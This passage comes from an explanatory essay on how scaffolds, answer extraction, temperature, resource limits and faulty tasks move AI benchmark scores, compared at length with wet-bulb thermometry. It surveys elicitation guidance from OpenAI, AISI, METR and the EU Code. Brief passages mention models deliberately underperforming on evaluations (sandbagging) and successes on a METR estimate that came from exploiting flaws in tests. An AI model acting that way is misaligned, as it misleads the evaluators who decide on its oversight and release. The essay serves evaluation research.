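Five models each attempted 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, three times per question in each of three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. All the unfinished runs involved Anthropic's models, and 314 of them failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its published software library did not recognise. The error affected only the two planning scaffolds and not ReAct, which used a different web tool.

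Starace therefore analysed the data both with and without the affected runs. The next table shows the percentages of correct answers without those runs, for Level 2 only. Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the differences between the scores shown because of rounding.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Widest gap | Widest gap if faulty runs count as wrong | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
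|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 9.7 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

For Opus, the gap is 14 or 28 points, depending on how the faulty runs are handled. It is 14 if all 43 affected planner-actor-rater runs would have failed anyway, and would be 31 if all 43 had succeeded. The fault seems to have occurred mainly in long runs, after the software had dropped earlier web addresses from the model's context. The questions in those runs may have been harder than average, which would make 28 somewhat too high.

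At Level 1, again excluding the faulty runs, the widest gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet, 6 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-5.5 and 3 for Opus. Haiku's result was enough to confirm the first hypothesis, that at least one model's score would vary by 10 points or more at this level.

Starace also expected planner-actor-rater to beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2 it clearly did for the three Claude models, but its advantages for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were small enough to be due to chance. Starace's prediction that planning first would help with questions involving documents failed, though the test was weak because only 16 questions had documents attached.

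The scaffolds also changed how the models worked. At Level 2, ReAct attempts averaged 22 tool calls, against 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. Attempts in which a tool call failed still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. The estimated cost of a correct Level 2 answer ranged from $0.23 for Gemini with planner-then-executor to $1.20 for Sonnet with planner-actor-rater, though the faulty runs inflated Sonnet's figure.

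The most serious limit is that the scaffolds did not all have the same tools. Starace had meant them to, but ReAct kept its standard set, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. Opus's scores differ by only 1.3 points between the planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, so most of its 28-point gap could come from the browser.

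The widest gap is also biased upward, because the highest of three noisy scores always exceeds the lowest, even if the scaffolds are equally good. GPT-5.5's widest gap of 6 points may be mostly noise. Its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, but the interval for each direct comparison between two scaffolds includes zero.

Starace planned to use the models' reasoning modes, in which they work through a problem before answering, but turned them off because of the cost. Many people use these models with reasoning on, and a model that already plans might gain less from a scaffold that plans for it. The answers to the questions are public, so some models may have memorised a few. Starace worked alone, and no other team has repeated the experiment.

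### Why stronger models were not less sensitive

A statistical test confirmed that sensitivity to the scaffold differed between models, but not in the way Starace predicted. Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, which is plausible because a capable model should be able to plan and catch its own mistakes without being told to. Within the Claude family, the gaps at Level 1 shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 13 for the next and 3 for the strongest. At Level 2, the gaps for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points.

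Starace offers two explanations and says the data don't show which is right. One is that on hard tasks, a strong model has more ability for a poor scaffold to waste. The other is a ceiling effect. At Level 1, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 each had a best score of about 84% or 85%, so there may have been little left to gain. At Level 2, Opus scored only 56% in ReAct, which left plenty of room for improvement.

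A third possible explanation is that the scaffolds had unequal tools. Between the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools, the Level 2 gaps followed the order Starace predicted, with 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. Within the Claude family, the prediction failed only in comparisons with ReAct. Across companies, it fails even with equal tools, because Gemini beat Sonnet in all three scaffolds but had a larger gap of 11 points.

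A larger experiment gives the prediction some support. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, once each. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Nine of the ten models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. The gap for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, was 39 points, partly because it had trouble with the tools in some scaffolds.

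These average scores gave partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, and it barely changed with the scaffold, but the share of tasks the model completed in full still varied by 9 points across scaffolds. Whether a strong model looks sensitive to the scaffold therefore depends partly on the scoring rule. On this evidence, evaluators still need to check the effect of the scaffold when a model is strong, but Starace's experiment does not establish that sensitivity grows with strength.

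### Older and smaller comparisons

According to Starace, a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified at 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. The 29-point gap is about as wide as Opus's on GAIA. But because the study compares two overall levels of effort, an evaluator can't tell from it which change mattered. Both the model and the benchmark are also now dated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) judges the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning the problems or their solutions may have been in models' training data.

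Later tests on the same benchmark found smaller effects. The Decoder reports that when the research group Epoch AI changed only the scaffold, GPT-5's score moved by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

Some headline figures come from very little data. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four scaffolds on retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o scored 67% with the best scaffold and 40% with the worst. It attempted only 15 tasks, once each per scaffold, so the difference is four tasks.

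### Prompts and answer extraction

Scores can differ even on a multiple-choice test with no scaffold. In 2023 users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that the model LLaMA-65B scored far lower there than in its developers' paper. The test was MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to three programs that ran the same questions in different ways.

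The prompts differed slightly. One program left out the line naming the subject, and only that one put the word "Choices" before the options. But the programs also extracted the answer differently:

- The original program looked at the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. Any other word the model might have preferred did not count.
- HELM, a program from Stanford University, took whatever the model would actually write next. If that was not the right letter, the answer was wrong.
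- The program behind the leaderboard, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, with the letter and all the words.

Suppose the model's most likely next word is "Zygote" and its most likely answer letter is C, which is correct. The original program marks the answer right, while HELM marks it wrong. The third program may mark it either way, depending on the probability the model assigns to the wording of each option.

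LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original program, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's program. GPT-NeoX-20B, however, scored higher with EleutherAI's program, at 33%, than with the other two, at about 26%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. For all eight models tested, the original program and HELM agreed to within 2.4 points despite their slightly different prompts. This suggests that scoring whole answers caused most of the discrepancy, but EleutherAI's program also changed the prompt, so the comparison cannot prove it.

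EleutherAI's contributors then changed their program to match the original. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reran the test with the same prompts and the same five worked examples for every model except Claude, and compared the results with the developers' own figures.

The Decoder reports that in Epoch AI's tests one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the configuration. Testing libraries use different default temperatures (0, 0.5 or 1.0). Bjarnason and colleagues found that the effect of temperature depends heavily on the model. DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of bugs at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 scored almost the same at 0.2 and at zero.

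### Memory, time and faulty tasks

The limits of the computer on which an agent writes and runs programs also affect its score. Engineers at Anthropic noticed this when their results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark lists the memory and processing power recommended for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded those figures even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

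Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results from running the same benchmark under six resource settings, from a strict limit to no limit, with the model, scaffold and tasks unchanged. Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, crashes caused by the system fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score did not change significantly, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose faster than crashes fell. With no limit, the score was 6 points higher than under the strict limit.

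The extra resources had begun to change what the test measured. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of software, which works when there is plenty of memory. When memory is limited, the attempt fails before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed either way.

Anthropic also varied memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and found that scores differed by only 1.5 points between the normal amount and five times as much. Those tasks need less memory. The engineers reproduced the main finding on several of Anthropic's models, but did not test other companies' models rigorously.

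Like WMO with airflow, Anthropic recommends a range. It suggests setting a guaranteed minimum and a hard maximum of resources for each task, close enough together that scores at the two ends differ by no more than noise. But a wet bulb's reading stays level as the airflow increases further, whereas the Terminal-Bench score began to climb again above three times the recommended resources.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted the method. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach. Token budgets can limit an agent in much the same way.

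Faults in the tasks also move scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects such as incomplete checks and outdated software in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points.

### Small effects on safety benchmarks

The result in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) differed from that of the GAIA experiment. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks). Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds, and Gringras analysed 60,112 answers, having registered most of the hypotheses and methods in advance.

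Averaged over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. The figure was 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer. Both differences are within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set beforehand as too small to matter. With the third scaffold, map-reduce, the figure fell to 68.6%.

Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model, and combines the results. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and Gringras found that the splitting step nearly always dropped the answer options. The copies were therefore answering an open question, and a final step had to turn their replies into a choice. When Gringras put the options back on a sample of 200 questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

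Gringras then tested question format separately, using 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of safe answers was higher in open-ended form, by 20 points on sycophancy, 6 on truthfulness and 5 on bias. On MMLU, included for comparison, scores were 9 points lower in open-ended form. A scaffold that showed the whole question to every copy of the model made almost no difference within either format. In multiple-choice form, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct both with and without it.

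The format effect includes a change of scoring method, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open ones. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from the judge. Scoring errors can be large. In a side experiment, a fault in the program that searched for answers created a false gap of 48 points, which Gringras found by reading the raw responses.

Some large effects also cancel out in the small averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19. The critic scaffold improved truthfulness by 4 points but cut accuracy from 85% to 68% on bias questions whose passage contained the answer. Gringras concludes that evaluators have to test each configuration separately. A remaining weakness is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under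 test.

### Why the findings differ

The two experiments differed in how much the model depended on its scaffold. A GAIA question may require a model to find a web page, open a file and combine the two, so a scaffold with poor tools can make the question impossible to answer. A bias question includes all the information the model needs. Gringras's ReAct scaffold offered only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and models used a tool in just a quarter of the runs with a usable record. In the rest, the scaffold called the model once, much as in the direct condition. The two results are therefore compatible if scaffolds matter mainly when they change what a model can see or do. The lost answer options fit this account, since they are the one case where a scaffold removed something the model needed.

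The same effect can also look large or small depending on how researchers summarise their results. Gringras reports that scaffolds explain only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, but each outcome is a single safe or unsafe answer, and most of the variation comes from differences between questions. A rough calculation from the four average rates gives about 0.4%, even though map-reduce lowers the average by 7 points. Zhang and colleagues instead compare average scores, which leaves out the differences between questions, and find that scaffolds cause nearly eight times as much variance as models.

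That ratio depends on which models are tested. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three with similar scores. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers a much wider range of models and many benchmarks, finds the reverse, with a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst models and 9 points between the best and worst scaffolds. *DeltaScience* (2026), a test on scientific problems, reports 11 points from changing the scaffold and 5 or 6 from changing the model. The scaffold effects in all three studies are roughly 9 to 13 points. The studies disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more mainly because some compared models that were more alike than others did.

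None of these experiments ran the same scaffolds, with the same tools, on both single questions and long tasks. An experiment that did could test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, scaffolds that preserve the question and the tools should make little difference to scores on single questions and more to scores on long tasks.

The following table lists the main effects in percentage points. The last row gives the variation to expect when nothing changes.

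| Condition | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, on tasks with many steps | 6 to 28 at GAIA Level 2, or 1 to 26 with equal tools (Starace); 5 to 10 for nine models and 39 for a tenth (Yao and colleagues) | Strong that the effect exists; weak on its size for an untested model |
| Scaffold, on safety questions | Under 2 on average, or 7 if the answer options are lost (Gringras) | Strong for the average, which hides shifts of up to 19 for single models |
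| Overall elicitation effort | 29 (Pimpale and colleagues) | Weak: one old model, many changes at once |
| Multiple-choice or open format | From 9 lower to 20 higher in open form (Gringras) | Moderate: 220 questions, and the scoring method changed too |
| Answer extraction on MMLU | Up to 15 (Hugging Face) | Strong for the older models tested, though prompts also differed |
| Temperature | 11 for one model, almost none for another (Bjarnason and colleagues) | Strong for these models: ten runs per setting |
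| Memory and processor limits | 6 on Terminal-Bench, 1.5 on SWE-bench for memory alone (Anthropic) | Moderate: controlled, but one company's models |
| Faulty tasks | Up to 12 (Buchanan and colleagues) | Moderate: 19 agents, one benchmark |
| None (identical repeat runs) | 2 to 6 between the best and worst of ten (Bjarnason and colleagues) | Strong for SWE-bench Verified; larger with fewer tasks |

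## Deciding what the number is for

Changing the scaffold can move a score by 20 points or more, and which scaffold an evaluator should use depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from the score. The right conditions for a wet-bulb reading also depend on its purpose, so people who measure humidity treat wind and sun in the opposite way from people who measure heat stress.

### The wet bulb in heat-stress work

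Sunlight and calm air cause errors in a humidity measurement. But a safety officer deciding whether to give road workers a break needs a reading that includes the effects of sun and wind, because both also act on the workers, whose sweat cools their skin much as water cools the thermometer's sleeve. The officer therefore uses a natural wet bulb, whose reading, according to *Changes in wet bulb globe temperature and risk to heat-related hazards*, reflects how sun and wind affect the body's ability to cool itself by sweating.

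This reading goes into the *wet-bulb globe temperature* (WBGT), an index of heat stress. The index dates from the 1950s, when military training camps needed a way to control heat illness, as Carter, Zaitchik and colleagues (2020) recount in *Methods for Estimating Wet Bulb Globe Temperature From Remote and Low‐Cost Data*. Outdoors in the sun, it is a weighted average of three temperatures:

WBGT = 0.7·Tnw + 0.2·Tg + 0.1·Ta

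Tnw is the natural wet-bulb temperature and Ta is the ordinary air temperature. Tg is the globe temperature, measured by a thermometer inside a black sphere that absorbs radiant heat. The weights match those in the international standard ISO 7243 (*Ergonomics of the thermal environment*, third edition, 2017). Without direct sun, the formula becomes 0.7·Tnw + 0.3·Tg. The globe gets less weight in sunlight because it overestimates the sun's direct heat.

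Specialists standardize the instrument and the procedure but leave the bulb exposed to the wind and sun. ISO's *Hot environments* (1989) specifies a sensor about 6 mm across and 30 mm long, a clean white wick, distilled water and a globe 150 mm in diameter. It also warns that a natural wet bulb and a psychrometer give different temperatures. Under the 2017 edition, which replaced it, users should measure at the height of the worker's abdomen for about an hour, preferably in the middle of a summer day. If conditions vary around the worker, they should measure where the heat stress is highest.

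### The same air, two wet bulbs

Suppose the air is at 30 °C and 50% relative humidity, and the pressure is 1000 hPa. A shielded wet bulb in a strong airflow reads 22.0 °C. Out in the sun, the globe reads 42 °C and the wind is 1 m/s. Carter and colleagues use a set of empirical equations to estimate the natural wet bulb from the shielded one. When the globe is at least 4 °C warmer than the air and the wind is between 0.1 and 1 m/s, the equation is

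Tnw = Tw + 0.25·(Tg − Ta) + 0.10/v^1.1 − 0.2

where Tw is the shielded wet-bulb temperature and v is the wind speed in metres per second. The radiant heat adds 3.0 °C and the last two terms together subtract 0.1 °C, so the natural wet bulb reads 24.9 °C. A different formula, in *Measuring Heat Stress for Human Health in Cities*, gives 25.2 °C if the sunlight amounts to 800 watts per square metre.

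With the natural wet bulb at 24.9 °C, the WBGT is 17.4 + 8.4 + 3.0, or 28.8 °C. If the officer used the shielded reading of 22.0 °C by mistake, the result would be 26.8 °C. The US occupational-health thresholds that Carter and colleagues apply allow continuous work below 28 °C, but only 45 to 60 minutes in each hour between 28 and 29 °C. The shielded instrument is better for measuring humidity, but using it here would lead the officer to allow continuous work when people should rest for part of each hour. If the wind then fell to 0.2 m/s and the globe stayed at 42 °C, the natural wet bulb would rise to 25.4 °C and the WBGT to 29.2 °C, where the thresholds allow only 30 to 45 minutes of work per hour.

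The opposite mistake is just as bad. An observer who put 24.9 °C into the psychrometer formula with the coefficient for strong airflow would calculate a relative humidity of 66% instead of 50%.

Outdoor measurements show differences of this size. For *Quantifying the influence of a permanent shade pavilion structure on WBGT*, Grundstein, Yeargin and colleagues (2026) took 309 pairs of readings on seven days in Athens, Georgia, with one instrument on a sunny field and another under a metal-roofed pavilion beside it. The natural wet bulb averaged 2.9 °C higher in the sun, and the WBGT 4.1 °C higher. The air temperature and the dew point were each only about 1 °C higher, which would have raised a shielded wet bulb reading by roughly 1 °C. In the sun, 64% of the readings were high enough to require changes to sports practice under the heat rules for Georgia's high schools, compared with 4% in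 the shade.

The trial is weaker evidence about wet bulbs than about shade because, according to Carter and colleagues, this type of instrument has no wick. It measures radiant heat with a small globe and calculates the natural wet bulb using the same equations as the example above.

### Three kinds of claim about a model

For AI models, the clearest attempt to match the set-up to the claim is OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which the company published in May. It divides the claims that evaluators test into three kinds and recommends a scaffold for each:

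- *Strong elicitation* supports a claim that a model can do certain tasks when the tester tries hard to draw out its best performance. The tester should use the strongest credible scaffold, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use.
- *Controlled comparison* supports a claim that one model outperforms another under shared conditions. The tasks, scoring and budget stay fixed. All the models run in one shared scaffold, or in a fixed set of scaffolds that the tester chose beforehand.
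- *Safeguard robustness* supports a claim that a model's protections are sufficient against a particular kind of adversary. The scaffold should be as strong as that adversary could credibly use, within a stated budget.

An evaluator may also run each model in the scaffold that suits it best and compare the results. OpenAI asks that reports label this as a comparison of systems, because both the models and the scaffolds differ.

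The right scaffold depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its scaffold condensed earlier material to keep the relevant parts available. A shared scaffold without that feature could still support a controlled comparison, but the results would understate what GPT-5.5 can do.

OpenAI is writing about tests of its own models, so it has a stake in how outsiders run them. For controlled comparisons of coding agents, it offers its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as an example of a shared scaffold. An outside evaluator should check whether that favours OpenAI's models, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that one model did better in the scaffold its developers had used to train it. The division into claims does not depend on Codex, and a rival developer could adopt it unchanged. OpenAI's interest is also mixed, because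 strong elicitation may produce impressive scores but may also reveal dangerous abilities that delay a release.

### Why safety testers look for an upper limit

In a safety test, the tester learns more from a success than from a failure. If a model completes a dangerous task, and the tester has ruled out cheating and memorised answers, the model can do it. If the model fails or scores low, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too small a budget.

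The reasoning can be put in symbols. Let C be all the set-ups available to someone who might misuse the model, and let s(c) be the model's true success rate in set-up c. The danger depends on the highest value of s(c) anywhere in C. The tester has time to try only some of those set-ups, which form a smaller collection T, so

max s(c) over T ≤ max s(c) over C

The best result in T is a lower bound on what the misuser could achieve. The two sides are equal only if T happens to include a set-up as good as any in C. Further searching can raise the bound but not lower it. (Because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, the tester should run the winning set-up again on new tasks.)

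Testers can do better than this if they have access that a misuser lacks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this advantage may justify a claim of adequate elicitation for misuse. The tester might use a version of the model without safety training, and might train it further, while the public can only send it monitored requests. If the tester still can't get the model to do a task, members of the public are unlikely to manage it.

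Barnett and Thiergart see no such solution for the risk that a model causes harm on its own initiative. Without a human misuser whose resources set the standard, the tester has to get close to the model's true limit. But the tester may not know the best methods, and the model may deliberately underperform, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. Barnett and Thiergart consider it unclear how anyone could then justify a claim of full elicitation.

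The token budget causes a similar difficulty. OpenAI cites a test of hacking skills in which the UK government's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, because a low success rate can still matter when attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs $5 and one in fifty works, a success costs $250 on average.

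### How testers search for the limit

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist with three aims, which its researchers follow when they look for a model's upper limit. For scientific rigour, they establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. To share knowledge, they report results in a common format, including failed attempts. For what the institute calls craftsmanship, they find and fix gross failures, give the model suitable tools and try every prompting technique that might help.

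The checklist standardises how teams search for a prompt and scaffold but leaves the final choice open. Two teams could follow it and end up with different scaffolds for the same model, so it is closer to a rule for calibrating a thermometer screen than to a rule for building one. The institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and acknowledges that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that are still evolving.

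It also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of malicious actor, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. An upper limit therefore always applies to a particular kind of actor. A model that gives a novice little help might give a well-funded team a great deal.

An earlier set of guidelines, which the evaluation organisation METR published in March 2024, tackled the question of which failures a tester should repair. METR proposed two sets of tasks. Testers improve their prompts, tools and training on a development set, then measure the model on a separate test set. They sort the failures into three groups:

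- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. The model refuses on ethical grounds, for example, or a bug cuts off its instructions. Testers repair these even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Testers do their best to reduce them on the development set, but leave any that occur in the final test.
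- *Trade-offs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. A model that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens. Testers may repair these as they do spurious failures, or work on them beforehand and accept whatever remains.

At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then checks this claim by trying to find one.

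METR had not run a full evaluation by this method and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had also not shown by experiment that failures fall naturally into these groups. The guidelines are now more useful as history than as a current standard, although the distinction between a model's limits and a tester's mistakes is still central.

Searching hard for high scores can also produce estimates that are too high. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A tester can also exaggerate a risk by using a budget that no realistic attacker would have. These are reasons to inspect successes and limit the budget, but they don't make a low score from a weak attempt more reassuring.

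### What the EU Code asks for

European rules require developers to search for the upper limit and also to consider how people will use the model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, is part of a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code or by other means. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. The Code was still in use that October, when the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on another of the Code's commitments.

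The chapter defines elicitation as technical work that enhances a model so that testers can accurately measure the full range of capabilities it can likely attain. Developers who sign the Code commit to using at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The chapter lists techniques such as more computing time, better scaffolds and tools, prompt engineering and further training.

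It then requires testers, at a minimum, to match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, for instance with an equivalent scaffold or the same access to tools. Testing teams need enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would artificially lower their estimates. For most risks and methods, the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate.

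Another part of the chapter lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher than those of an accepted reference model, apart from minor differences. The new model then needs no independent external evaluation. Suppose both models would score 70% in the same good scaffold, but the new one would score 80% in a better scaffold that suits only it. The shared scaffold would make them look equal, even though the new model is more capable when a skilled user runs it. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring that the developer have no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased, and that it allow a wide safety margin for measurement error.

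### Performance as ordinary users meet it

OpenAI's three kinds of claim do not include how well a model works for the people who ordinarily use it. A hospital choosing software for its clerks needs to know this, and can't learn it from a skilled attacker's best result or a score in a bare research scaffold. OpenAI comes close when it asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test in Codex, because users are likely to encounter the models there. The EU's requirement to match the expected context has a similar effect. Both treat ordinary use as part of a search for capability, but an evaluator may also want to measure ordinary use itself.

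In that case, some of the failures that METR would repair belong in the score. METR counts a failure as spurious if it arises because the developer tuned the model to work well as a product rather than to do well on tests. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 40, refuses 10, fails 5 because the tester's software cut off the instructions, and gets the other 45 wrong. It would solve all 15 of the refused and cut-off tasks if the tester removed the obstacles. A tester looking for the upper limit reports 55%. A tester interested in ordinary use repairs the software, because users would never encounter that bug, but counts the refusals as failures and reports 45%. The refusals, like sunlight on a wet bulb, are an error for one purpose and part of the result for the other.

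An evaluation can aim to find an upper limit, compare models or describe ordinary use. Describing ordinary use is closest to the natural wet bulb, because in both cases the tester leaves in place the conditions that people encounter. Maximum elicitation is more like the fan of an aspirated psychrometer, since the tester pushes a condition as far as possible. A wet bulb's reading levels off as airflow increases, but the hacking scores had not levelled off at the highest setting tried.

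The comparison with ordinary use is also imperfect. Farmhands in the same field work under much the same sun, but users of the same model write different prompts, pay for different tools and give up after different numbers of attempts. An evaluator has to sample those habits and report the spread. Ordinary use doesn't always mean weak elicitation. A programmer with a good commercial coding tool may get better results than a researcher who turns off the model's reasoning mode to save money, as Starace did.

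Heat-stress specialists also lean towards caution. They measure at the hottest spot during the hottest part of the day to find the worst exposure a worker is likely to meet, not the average one. An evaluator could similarly test the most capable product that ordinary users can easily buy, although this would not cover an attacker who builds something better.

Finally, ISO can attach limits to the WBGT, chosen so that people can sustain the heat stress for a working day of up to eight hours. If a reading exceeds them, the employer must reduce the stress or carry out a more detailed analysis. Even so, ISO calls the index a screening method, and Parsons (2006), in *Heat Stress Standard ISO 7243 and its Global Application*, finds that it is limited by the need to estimate the body's heat production and the effects of clothing. AI evaluators have no comparable table for converting a benchmark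 score into an amount of harm.

The table lists what to hold fixed and what to improve for each kind of claim. The last column gives a conclusion that the resulting number cannot support.

| Claim | Condition to fix | Condition to optimise | Conclusion this forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| The air has this humidity | Shielding, a strong airflow and the matching coefficient | None once the airflow is strong enough | "It is safe to work in the sun" |
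| This place puts workers under this much heat stress | Sensor design, position and formula, with wind and sun left as they are | None, though the tester picks the hottest likely time and spot | "The air has this humidity", if calculated with the psychrometer formula |
| The model can do this task (strong elicitation) | Tasks, scoring and a stated maximum budget | Prompts, scaffold, tools and, where relevant, further training | "It can do no better than this" |
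| Model A outperforms model B (controlled comparison) | Tasks, scoring, tools, budget and a scaffold or set of scaffolds chosen in advance | Nothing for one model alone | "This is the most that either model can do" |
| The protections withstand this adversary (safeguard robustness) | The protections under test and the adversary's assumed skill and budget | The tester's effort within those limits | "They withstand a more capable adversary" |
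| Ordinary users get this performance | The product's usual settings and a representative sample of users' requests | Nothing beyond what users do themselves | "A skilled attacker could do no better" |

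## Choosing how much elicitation to fix

An evaluator who knows what a score is for still has to decide how large a budget to allow. Meteorologists had an easier choice with airflow, because the psychrometer coefficient levels off at higher speeds, where departures from the specification cause little error. If the bulbs read 20 and 15 °C and the airflow halves without the observer noticing, the error in the calculated humidity depends on the starting speed. On Harrison and Wood's wind-tunnel curve, it is less than 0.1 percentage points for a fall from 3 to 1.5 m/s, but about 2 points for a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 m/s.

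### The levelling-off test

Purwowibowo, Tistomo and Soleh (2015), in *Characterization of Metrologi LIPI’s Psychrometer*, call the speed above which airflow no longer affects the reading the "minimum necessary wind velocity". It can range from 0.2 to 5 m/s, depending on the instrument's construction. At an Indonesian metrology institute, they tested a new psychrometer at two fan speeds. At 12 volts, a coefficient of 8.3 gave humidities that were typically 2.8 points off. At 5 volts, which would have suited a portable version, the best coefficient rose to 11.3 and the typical error to 7.7 points. The error stayed large even with a new coefficient because in slow air no single coefficient suited both dry and humid conditions.

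The levelling-off of the coefficient suggests testing any proposed standard condition by doubling or halving it and checking whether the reading changes by more than its users can tolerate. Software can enforce a token limit exactly, so evaluators don't need a plateau to protect against accidental changes like those a failing fan causes in wet-bulb measurements. A plateau would still help them, because two laboratories that chose different token budgets within it would get nearly the same score.

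### Seven benchmarks in one scaffold

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and three colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), looked for such level stretches in AI scores in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, always in the same simple ReAct scaffold. They also included AISI's earlier results on two hacking benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five.

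In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task. The scaffold reported whether each answer was right in five of the attempts and only acknowledged the answers in the other five. The model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens, began to repeat itself, or the scaffold reported a correct answer. When the text grew too long for the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary.

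The researchers recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score, and drew the curve

S(t) = (1/N)·Σ sᵢ·1(κᵢ ≤ t)

N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the best score in attempt *i*, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it reached that score. 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals one if the attempt reached its best score within t tokens, and zero otherwise. S(t) is therefore the average score by the time each attempt has used t tokens.

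The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the largest one tested. For the two software benchmarks, the researchers estimated the usual budget from published limits on time or turns, and the table gives the upper end of their estimate. The gain per doubling is a rough calculation from the other columns.

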